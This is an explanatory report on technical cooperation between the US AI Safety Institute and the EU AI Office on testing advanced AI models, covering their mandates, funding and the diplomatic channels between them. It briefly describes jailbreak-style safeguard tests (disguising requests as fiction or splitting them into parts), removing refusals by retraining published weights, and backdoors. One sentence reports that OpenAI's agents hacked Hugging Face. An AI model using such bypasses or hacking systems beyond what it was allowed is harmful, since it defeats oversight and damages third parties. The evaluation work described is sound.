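# Technical cooperation between the US AI Safety Institute and the EU AI Office on evaluating advanced AI models

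## The two bodies and what they test

The US AI Safety Institute and the EU AI Office opened official contact in 2024 to exchange knowledge about how to test the most capable AI models. The US institute is a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It has changed its name twice, and since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024, the office supervises companies that offer general-purpose AI models. Both also belong to an international network of government testing bodies.

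### Model evaluation

In a model evaluation, the evaluator sets tasks for an AI model, runs the model on them under stated conditions and scores the results by a stated rule. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes safety evaluations as tests across tasks that show how a system behaves and what it can do in areas of risk, such as cyber, chemical or biological misuse. The paper treats these tests as central to the work of the British, American and Japanese institutes, the earliest of their kind.

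Some evaluations measure capability, meaning what a model can do when given a task. For example, an evaluator might give a model a program with a known security flaw and a way to run code, then record whether it produces a working attack. Biology evaluations usually measure "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it.

A test of tendencies instead measures what a model does without being asked to. For example, an evaluator can ask a model the same political question in fifty wordings and count how many answers repeat a government's propaganda. In a 2026 cost estimate for the US institute's work, the think tank IFP lists propaganda among the things that even a minimal version of the institute would check for in foreign models.

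Safeguard tests check the protections around a model. The evaluator takes a request that the model should refuse, disguises it as fiction or splits it into harmless-looking parts, and counts how often the model complies. These tests cannot replace capability tests, because a model may refuse every dangerous request and still have the dangerous knowledge. If its developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), users can retrain it until it stops refusing. IFP says that how to test for robustness to such attacks is an open research problem, as is how to test for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

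The results of all these kinds of test depend on the test conditions as well as the model. A model that fails a bare question may answer it correctly after seeing a worked example. Evaluators call the software around a model its scaffolding, and it may let the model run code, search the web, keep notes or check its own work. IFP points out that performance depends more and more on scaffolding, so an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do has to try different set-ups. A failure under one set-up is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

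If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 10 per cent, the chance is about 65 per cent over ten attempts and more than 99 per cent over fifty. Real attempts are seldom independent, because a model tends to repeat its errors, so the formula usually overstates the gain from repeated attempts. Whether an evaluator should report the success rate for one attempt or for many depends on the danger. An attacker who can easily check whether an intrusion worked will try again, whereas somebody following a laboratory procedure may learn of a mistake only after weeks of work.

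Scoring can mislead in either direction. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), quotes Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, on an AI agent that books a flight. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight. An agent can pass that check after making a serious mistake along the way, and an evaluator sees the mistake only by reading all of its steps. IFP adds that a model can also fail because the test question is faulty, or reach the answer by brute force, trying possibilities until one fits. To tell these cases apart, evaluators read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning. In AI 800-3, NIST argues that evaluations become more valid when evaluators state the statistical model they use to analyse the results.

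Two agencies can therefore test the same model without making errors and still get different numbers. Each needs to know how the other ran the test before it can use the other's results.

### The US institute

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month the British government announced its own. Araujo and colleagues put the US institute's staff at around a dozen and its funding at $10 million in October 2024. The institute had no regulatory powers, and its parent, NIST, has no general power to regulate companies.

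The institute first changed its name on 3 June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it inside NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presents the change as a break with regulation, though most of the tasks it lists are technical. CAISI was to help industry develop voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign models, including any backdoors in them, and to coordinate testing with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence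 agencies.

CAISI was also to represent US interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The AI Office enforces the kind of foreign rules Lutnick had in mind, so since 2025 the US institute has had a mandate to resist, at least in part, the work of its European partner.

The second change of name followed an executive order, signed by President Trump on 29 September 2026, that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. Yadav's *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* reports that the order gives the president's science adviser 60 days to work out a federal definition. Until then, the new term covers the same technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super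 Intelligence Force’*. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than people, so European readers of American documents now have to keep the two senses apart.

The order is probably the reason for the new name, CAISSI, which was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The center's listed tasks have hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 list with "SI" in place of "AI" and a few small changes, such as dropping references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The list still includes resisting foreign regulation.

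The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the institute's budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, from July 2026, gives the same figure for fiscal 2026 and each of the two previous years. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from members of the House of Representatives, compares it with the $55 million that Congress appropriated for NIST's AI research and measurement science and the $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole. The institute thus receives about half of one per cent of NIST's funding.

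Some accounts put the institute's funding at $15 million instead. The institute spread a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund over fiscal 2025 and 2026, and these accounts add half of it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* uses the larger figure and says the British institute has almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff. The funding comparison roughly agrees with the Associated Press's, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and almost six times $15 million is just under $90 million.

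IFP puts the full yearly cost of one technical employee at about $350,000, so a $10 million budget would pay for fewer than 30 of them, with nothing left for computing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the House science committee in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in private companies. The quality of the institute's staff may make up for some of the shortage. Transformer reported that month that many people thought the institute had some of the best technical staff in Washington, and it named Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, as head of AI safety. The Associated Press has since reported that staff have left and that the institute has no permanent director. The institute can also draw on a taskforce for testing national-security risks, which NIST says had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

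Proposals for more money differ widely. IFP estimates that a limited institute would need $26 million a year, and that one able to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan would need $84 million. IFP advocates an increase, but it based the estimate partly on staffing at comparable bodies. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 asks for $27 million. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said he expected the real need to be closer to $100 million.

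### The AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect on 21 February 2024. The Commission acted after negotiators had reached political agreement on the AI Act but before the Act was adopted, so that preparations could begin at once. The Office is part of the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission's digital policy department, rather than an independent agency, and it works under that department's annual plan. The Office helps prepare formal decisions, which the Commission then takes.

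The founding decision requires the Office to develop tools, methods and benchmarks for measuring the capabilities of general-purpose models, monitor those models for unforeseen risks, and evaluate them when it investigates a possible breach of the rules. The Office must also promote "the Union approach to trustworthy AI" in other countries. Since the American body has instructions to guard against foreign regulation, each body must defend its own government's approach while working with the other.

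The May 2026 version of the European Commission's *European AI Office* puts the office's staff at more than 125, including technology specialists, lawyers, economists and policy specialists. The office has six units, a lead scientific adviser and an adviser for international affairs. One unit is called "AI Safety", and the others deal with regulation and compliance, robotics, innovation policy, health, and the use of AI for the good of society. Comparing the figure of 125 with the US institute's staff would be misleading, because many of these people have no role in testing models.

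Funding is also hard to compare. Araujo and colleagues give a figure of €46.5 million for the AI Office, but they describe it as set-up funding, not a yearly budget. Under the founding decision, the Office's officials come from existing posts in the department, and the Digital Europe Programme, an EU spending programme, funds its operations.

The AI Office can turn to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, for scientific help. The Office's founding decision names the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which is part of the Joint Research Centre, as a partner in evaluating and testing general-purpose models. The European Centre first worked on the algorithms that large online platforms use to rank and recommend content. A panel of independent scientists also advises the Office and can alert it to risks.

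### Models with systemic risk

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one, such as a large language model, that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. They must evaluate these models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

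A model falls into this category when it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This threshold rises as the most advanced models improve. The risk must also be one that could spread widely and either significantly affect the EU market or harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

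Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, unless its provider can show otherwise. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Engineers commonly estimate the total as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of training tokens (fragments of text). By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters would fall just under the threshold if trained on 15 trillion tokens (9 × 10^24 operations) and exceed it if trained on 20 trillion (1.2 × 10^25).

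Compute is useful as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. But it is a rough measure of danger. Better training methods produce the same capabilities with less compute, and the total excludes the compute a finished model uses to answer. To account for this, the Act lets the Commission add a model below the threshold to the category on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users, and change the threshold itself. US law gives the institute no corresponding category. The institute's mandate names kinds of risk but does not specify which models it should examine.

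The two bodies differ mainly in their legal authority. The US institute tests an unreleased model when the developer consents, and Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to act on what it finds. OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) describes the AI Office as the only authority that supervises providers of general-purpose models across the EU. The Office is backed by the Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate a model and impose fines. If both bodies ran the same test on the same model, a bad result would be advice to the company and the government in the US, but could become evidence in a case against the company in the EU.

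## The official channel between Washington and Brussels

The US institute and the AI Office agreed to cooperate through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum of American cabinet members and European commissioners. The United States and the EU set it up at a summit in Brussels on 15 June 2021, according to the European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council*. Its agenda covered AI, semiconductors, export controls, mobile networks and clean energy. Members could announce joint plans but could not bind their governments. Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, called the Council the premier platform for transatlantic coordination on AI, but concluded that its non-binding nature limited its impact.

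### The Joint Roadmap

The Council's plan for AI testing came out of its third ministerial meeting, held outside Washington on 5 December 2022. USTR's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022) lists Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the Commission, among the co-chairs. The plan, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022), is dated 1 December, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The US institute and the AI Office did not exist yet, and the AI Act was still a proposal. The roadmap covers AI systems in general and mentions large models mainly as a difficulty for testers, because they behave in complex ways and show "emergent capabilities", abilities that nobody deliberately built in.

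The drafters acknowledged that the two governments might disagree about who should assess risks, who should be legally responsible for managing them, and how much to leave to voluntary measures. They looked for technical work that would be useful under either system, and settled on shared terms, standards and tools, and risk monitoring.

The work on terms was meant to produce compatible definitions of words such as risk, harm, bias, robustness, safety and security. Much of the other work depended on these definitions. If one laboratory uses "robustness" for performance on unusual inputs and another uses it for resistance to deliberate attack, they can publish "robustness" results that measure different things.

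On standards, the two sides planned to survey the work of international standards bodies, choose subjects of common interest and encourage their experts to take part. They would start with trustworthiness, bias and risk management. They also planned a public online hub of metrics and methods for measuring AI systems, with agreed criteria for what to include. The Roadmap states explicitly that the choice of metrics for the hub would not constrain or prejudge either side's regulation. Officials from the Commission and NIST repeated the point at a later event for companies and civil society. The European Commission's *TTC Working Group 1* (2023), a one-page report of that event, says that both sides would retain "full autonomy", that the Council would not produce standards, and that the hub was a longer-term aim.

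The plans for monitoring risks came closest to what the two bodies now do. One plan was for a tracker of known and emerging risks, which officials would update with data on incidents and harms. Another was for "interoperable tests and evaluations", whose results both sides could use. The drafters saw that this would be hard, because an accuracy figure alone cannot show whether a system is acceptable to deploy. An error rate that is tolerable in a film recommender may be too high for a medical device. They planned to agree on a research method for such tests first, and later to create benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that drew on studies of real incidents.

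The implementation plan sorts these tasks into short-term and long-term objectives but gives no dates or budget. Its first step was to create three expert groups, one for each area of work.

Some critics wanted more from the Roadmap, while others feared it would do too much. *EU and US set out plan to create rules of the road* (Science|Business, 2022) reported that some critics thought the two governments were not going far enough to protect democracy and human rights from AI. In *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023), consumer advocates objected to the joint definitions. They argued that if officials agreed on the meaning of "bias" before the EU had finished the AI Act, a narrow definition could leave out kinds of discrimination that EU law covers, and elected legislators would have had no say in it.

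### The list of terms

The Council launched the three expert groups at its fourth ministerial meeting, in May 2023, according to AmCham Norway's *Input on the first edition of TTC WG1 EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy*. At the same meeting, it issued a list of 65 AI terms, which Digital Policy Alert's *Issued US-EU Trade and Technology Council Joint Statement* dates to 31 May.

The experts dealt with the consumer advocates' objection by limiting the list. In the first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, they said they were not seeking "complete harmonisation" between the two legal systems, and they left out terms that legislators on either side were still defining. This protected the legislative process, but it meant the first list lacked the terms that were about to gain legal force in Europe.

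From 27 October to 24 November 2023, the Commission and NIST invited outside experts to comment and received 34 contributions. Six experts handled the revision: three from NIST, one from the Commission's digital department and two from European research organisations. The comments addressed 41 of the 65 terms. The six experts set aside 14 of these because the suggestions did not meet their criteria, considered changes to the other 27, and amended 24. They also added 13 new terms. In April 2024, after negotiators had settled the content of the AI Act, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council published the second edition, which includes definitions of bias, harmful bias and discrimination.

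Nobody commented on the remaining 24 terms, which the experts took as evidence of an emerging consensus. This is weak evidence, since people may also have skipped definitions they had no use for.

The experts adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. They defined accuracy as the closeness of an estimate to the true value. Definitions like these help officials understand each other's documents, but they do not specify the test conditions on which results depend.

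The list is also the only finished product of the Roadmap that the two governments reported in their April 2024 joint statement on AI, sixteen months after they adopted the plan. They did not mention the hub of metrics or the risk tracker in the statement.

### The Leuven commitment

At the Council's sixth meeting, in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024, the US AI Safety Institute and the EU AI Office committed to "establishing a Dialogue to deepen their collaboration", according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024). The statement says their leaders had already briefed one another on their approaches and mandates. The Dialogue was meant particularly to help their scientific organisations exchange information on "benchmarks, potential risks, and future technological trends". The US and the EU expected this cooperation to advance the Roadmap,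 which they called essential to limiting divergence between their systems of AI governance.

The two bodies committed only to talk to each other. They did not promise to test a model together, exchange test results, or help each other get access to models. They also did not agree on how to protect confidential information, which they would need to do before discussing an unreleased model in any detail.

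The joint statement commits the two bodies only to exchanging information, with benchmarks as one example of a subject, but some press coverage suggested something more ambitious. WTTL's *Trade & Technology Council Aims at AI* said the Dialogue was about "developing tools, methodologies, and benchmarks for measuring and evaluating AI models". Science|Business reported that the two bodies would "work together on tools to evaluate" models. This reading has some basis, because the Roadmap contains plans for such tools and the joint statement links the Dialogue to the Roadmap.

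Earlier the same month, the American and British governments had agreed to work together on safety tests for advanced AI. Asked to compare the two deals, Vestager told reporters that the European one was "broader in scope" because it covered benchmarks, methods and how to interpret each side's regulation as well as testing. The British deal covered fewer subjects but was more specific about what the partners would do.

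Vestager also said she worried most about harms such as a university rejecting an applicant because of skin colour, or a bank's AI system failing to recognise a person who wants a mortgage. The British government had concentrated on threats to national security, such as biological weapons. These priorities need different tests. To find discrimination, an evaluator typically compares a system's decisions about similar people from different groups, in a particular setting such as lending. Biological-weapons tests usually measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to make such a weapon. The Leuven commitment was broad enough for the two bodies to choose between these kinds of work, and it gave neither priority.

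Some people at the time expected the Leuven meeting to be the Council's last, because Donald Trump might return to the presidency. Raimondo defended the Council's record, calling EU-US collaboration on trade and technology "nearly night and day" compared with three years earlier.

### The dialogue of 11 July 2024

The Dialogue opened three months later at the Department of Commerce in Washington. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue*, Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST and an under secretary of commerce, initiated the Dialogue with Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department. Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US institute, and Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, led the technical discussion.

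They focused on watermarking and content authentication, government computing infrastructure, and AI for societal good, specifically weather modelling.

Watermarking puts a hidden signal into text, images or sound that an AI system generates. In one common method for text, the generator slightly favours certain words according to a secret key. Anyone with the key can count those words and estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote the text. In content authentication, software attaches a signed record to a file showing where it came from and how people have edited it. Rewording a text can weaken a watermark, and saving a file in another format can strip the record. Academics and representatives of civil society joined this session. Afterwards the two bodies expressed a shared interest in exploring good practices and tools for watermarking, and in promoting those tools in their own work.

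The government experts who took part reflected the other two topics. The US experts came from the Department of Energy, which runs some of the world's largest supercomputers, and from the National Science Foundation, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the State Department. The Commission's experts came from its Joint Research Centre, the AI Office and a department for emerging technologies. Others came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body that produces forecasts for much of Europe.

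Weather was an easy subject because the two governments already had a separate arrangement for joint research on AI for the public good, which covered extreme weather, energy and emergency response. Science|Business reported that its teams had spent more than 100 hours in scientific meetings in the six months before the Leuven meeting.

Model evaluation was not one of the three topics, although the two bodies had listed benchmarks first among their examples in April. It may still have come up, since NIST also mentions "best practices, key risks and other core questions related to AI". Watermarking also involves some measurement, because judging a detector requires counting how often it misses machine-made text and how often it flags human writing as machine-made. But the detector's error rates do not show whether a model can help somebody attack a computer network or make a pathogen, which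 is the kind of question both bodies were preparing to answer.

The timing may explain part of this. The AI Act was not yet in force, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so the AI Office had no models to supervise. The US institute was eight months old. Neither body had many results to share, and discussing watermarks or weather was unlikely to expose a company's secrets.

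NIST's announcement mentions no work plan, joint publication or date for a second meeting, and it is unclear whether the two bodies held another bilateral dialogue. They agreed in July that the next step was to build an international network of partners, an ambition already stated at that year's AI summit in Seoul. The network began in November 2024 and allowed the two bodies to work on testing with other governments.

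### The channel after January 2025

The American ministers who led the Leuven meeting left office with the Biden administration in January 2025. It is unclear whether either side formally ended the Trade and Technology Council, but it does not seem to have met at ministerial level again. In March 2026, the Commission's web page on the Council still presented the results of the Leuven meeting from almost two years earlier.

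The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* describes a rapid change in American policy on AI safety. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other leaders that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". A month later, NIST told its partner scientists to stop listing "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills they expected of members, and to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". In June, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute.

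The instruction to scientists may have mattered more to the channel than the speech. The two governments had built the 2022 Roadmap around "trustworthy AI" and had chosen bias as one of the first subjects for joint work on standards. The new administration also used the word bias, but for a different problem. The AI Office still had to enforce a law that covers risks to fundamental rights, so the Roadmap's work on discrimination lost its American partner. Both sides remained concerned about security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

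The German Marshall Fund judges that the Trump administration kept more of the earlier policy than its language suggested. The administration's AI Action Plan instructs CAISI, as the institute was now called, to evaluate advanced AI systems for national security risks. Federal agencies must still manage the risks of their own "high-impact" uses of AI, under rules that partly repeat Biden-era wording. The United States also stayed in the Network. The fund's analyst therefore advises Europeans to avoid the phrase "AI safety" and to propose cooperation on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy instead. The analyst suggests the Network and the team that writes the International AI Safety Report as places for this cooperation, but does not mention the Dialogue of 2024. This omission, about a year into Trump's second term, suggests that the Dialogue had lost its importance,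 although officials can also meet without announcing it.

The same analysis proposes that European officials build ties with American states. California's law on advanced AI requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to a state office, and New York has a similar law. The AI Office also receives incident reports, so regulators on both sides could compare what companies tell them. But a state office that collects reports cannot replace a federal laboratory that tests models. The arrangement would also be exposed to a dispute inside the United States, because in December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

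European policy also changed the channel. When Vestager spoke in 2024 of learning "how to understand and interpret regulatory approaches", the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models had not taken effect. By autumn 2026 the Commission was using the Act to question the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Technical exchanges now raise two problems that the two sides' discussions of weather models did not. An American official who explains a test method to the AI Office is helping a regulator of American companies, and the US institute has had orders since June 2025 to guard those companies against burdensome foreign rules.

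Access to the models became a source of tension in June 2026, when the Trump administration, citing national security, barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic complied by suspending them for all customers. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, quotes Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE, who said that countries cut off from such models could find themselves in "an extremely vulnerable position". The order made European governments more interested in a formal arrangement with Washington, but it also showed how easily Washington could withdraw the benefits of one.

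### France's proposal to the G7

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and tried to use it to promote cooperation on AI testing. The G7 is a group of seven large democracies, including the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings, so the group brought Washington and the Commission together without the Trade and Technology Council.

On 29 May ministers in Paris agreed the *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), which includes commitments on AI safety. In June the G7's leaders met at Evian and pledged closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that they also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which could give countries or companies outside the United States a way around the American restrictions in order to strengthen defence against cyberattacks. Such a scheme might give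 a European bank or security agency access to an advanced model, but it would not by itself give the AI Office a partner in testing.

Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for digital affairs, then sought a more specific agreement. She told the French Senate that she had held two ministerial meetings, in September and October, to win commitments to a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. According to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety*, which relays a report by Politico Europe, she said the effort failed because Washington wanted to follow its own approach. It would not join a statement with the other six countries and asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment.

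An anonymous White House official objected to the proposal itself, telling Politico Europe that it was a vaguely defined framework and that the administration was worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. The official also pointed to the president's Super Intelligence Force, a new body meant to bring government and industry together to speed up innovation and the safe release of models.

Both accounts could be true, but they suggest different chances of the United States joining later. If the Americans were mainly waiting for their own assessment, they could still join once it is finished. A more precise proposal could answer a complaint about vagueness. But if the administration objects to any standing international group, redrafting the proposal will not help. Each speaker had reasons to present the refusal in a particular way. Le Hénanff was explaining to her own parliament why an initiative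 had failed, and the White House official was defending a decision to stand apart from six allies.

The document from the October meeting gives some support to the complaint about vagueness. Because the ministers had no joint text, France published a chair's statement, in which a presidency summarises a discussion on its own authority. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the statement in detail, in Japanese. The statement mentions the high-level group only as one of several options that ministers could consider. The group would help the different parts of the G7 coordinate, including during serious, fast-moving incidents involving an advanced model. That is a much looser task than testing models. France may have proposed something more exact in the negotiations and then softened it when Washington refused.

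The statement's footnotes help explain the reason for wanting such a group. They list four existing G7 channels: one on digital policy, one for national cybersecurity agencies, one for cyber experts from finance ministries and central banks that reports to the finance ministers, and one on cyber issues under the foreign ministers. An AI model that breaks into banks would concern all four, but none of them is responsible for coordinating the others.

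The work described in the chair's statement is close to what the AI Office and the US institute each already do. Ministers discussed steps that developers could take to identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage, including before a model reaches the market. The risks they named were cyberattacks, unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. France also recorded a need to coordinate the sharing of information about incidents. The statement recommends existing organisations for the technical work, among them the Network, the international and European standards bodies and the OECD's working party on AI governance.

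It also recommends the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative from 2023. Under this framework, developers publish answers to a common set of questions about how they manage risk. In their Leuven statement, the US and the EU had already encouraged developers to follow the Hiroshima code of conduct, so this part of the 2024 programme has continued. By April 2025, 19 organisations had published answers, and by October 2026, 31 had done so under a revised version of the framework. Developers answer voluntarily and report on themselves. US and EU officials can read the answers but cannot use them to check whether a model is as safe as its developer claims.

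### Europe's next attempts

France took its case to a wider audience in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November. In it, "policy makers, researchers and developers" commit to building a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. The framework would rest on shared technical standards, tools and methods that keep pace with the models, and would build on what already exists. This is close to the Roadmap's plan for interoperable tests, but developers have now joined the commitment. Le Hénanff had told the senators that France would also pursue the matter within Europe, through INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation, and Inria, the public research institute for computer science.

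A US proposal met similar resistance in Europe. Washington wanted to expand Pax Silica, an alliance on AI supply chains, into a wider pact on economic security. Days before the planned endorsement in San Francisco in mid-November, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries were worried about vague definitions, the American use of "superintelligence" and their freedom to regulate. Although American and European experts had agreed on a definition of "AI system" in 2024, their governments were arguing by late 2026 about what to call the technology.

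The American midterm elections of November 2026 encouraged the Commission to renew its push for a global agreement on AI, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw cooperation with Congress as a way to open talks on governing AI worldwide, but expected it to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that the Commission was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She gave as a reason that OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and said that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

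A friendlier Congress can help only indirectly. Congress sets the US institute's budget and could give it legal duties, including working with foreign partners. But the president's officials run the institute and negotiate with other governments, and they turned down the French group. The new Congress does not sit until January 2027.

Le Hénanff planned to return to the G7 talks in December, but no result had emerged by early that month. The G7 did hold a meeting on AI in France around then, but it concerned competition policy, as described in the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 December. France's presidency ends with the year. Under the usual rotation, the United States, which declined the testing group, will take over in January 2027 and decide whether the group stays on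 the G7's agenda.

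## How the US institute gets a model to test

The US institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to provide it. The institute has announced agreements with five American developers: Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It needs no agreement to test a model whose weights are public, because anyone can download it. The institute has tested such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

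### The agreements with developers

Each of the 2024 agreements was a memorandum of understanding, which normally records what two sides intend to do without binding them. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda gave the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the two companies would also research how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks, and how to reduce those risks. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements left out some leading developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

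The institute, by then called CAISI, signed agreements with three more developers on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* emphasizes national security more than the 2024 announcement did, and adds the purpose of helping the government understand "the state of international AI competition". Neither announcement names Meta, which also develops advanced models.

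The government has not published the terms of its agreements with the companies, and *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a news summary from that month, reported that the administration had disclosed no details. Outsiders therefore do not know how long before release a developer must provide a model, or whether it has promised to wait for the results. In May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer. The work seems to have continued, because Transformer's sources said in July that CAISI was still testing advanced models.

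By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. That is about two a month if all of them took place after the first agreements. But NIST has not published a list, and it is unclear from its announcement whether the total includes tests made after release. The number of models tested may also be smaller than the number of evaluations, since the institute may have evaluated some models more than once.

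### Access, testing and feedback

Developers frequently give the institute a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can measure how well it performs tasks it would normally refuse. If a model refuses 95 of 100 requests to write attack code and succeeds at three of the other five, the evaluator cannot tell whether it could have done the 95 tasks it refused. If a version without safeguards succeeds at 60 of the same 100 tasks, the evaluator knows that only the safeguards prevent users from getting most of those results, and can then test how easily an attacker can bypass the safeguards.

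A version without safeguards is also more dangerous than the one the public will use, so the developer and the institute both have to protect it. It is unclear whether developers send the institute a copy of the weights or let it use the model on their own servers. Remote access reduces the risk of theft but may let the developer see the evaluators' questions.

The institute has a small staff and cannot employ specialists in every kind of weapon. On 20 November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs, to bring in experts from other agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists first members including the Defense Department and its National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of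 Health. They cover nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The members jointly develop new tests and run red-teaming exercises, in which experts act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from a model.

Some of this work has to be secret. An evaluator checking whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon needs to know the right answers, many of which are classified. The questions can also be sensitive, because they may reveal which parts of a design are difficult. The agreements of May 2026 therefore allow testing in classified environments. In 2025, Lutnick had instructed CAISI to lead "unclassified" evaluations, so other agencies may lead the classified ones while CAISI arranges access to the model.

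After testing, the evaluators give the developer feedback, and the developer decides what to change. In 2024 the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to Anthropic and OpenAI. In its 2026 announcement, NIST wrote of "driving voluntary product improvements". There is little public evidence of how much the feedback achieves. Transformer found that the system cards (the safety documents published with a model) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found less, or the developers may have had reasons to keep its findings private, such as classification.

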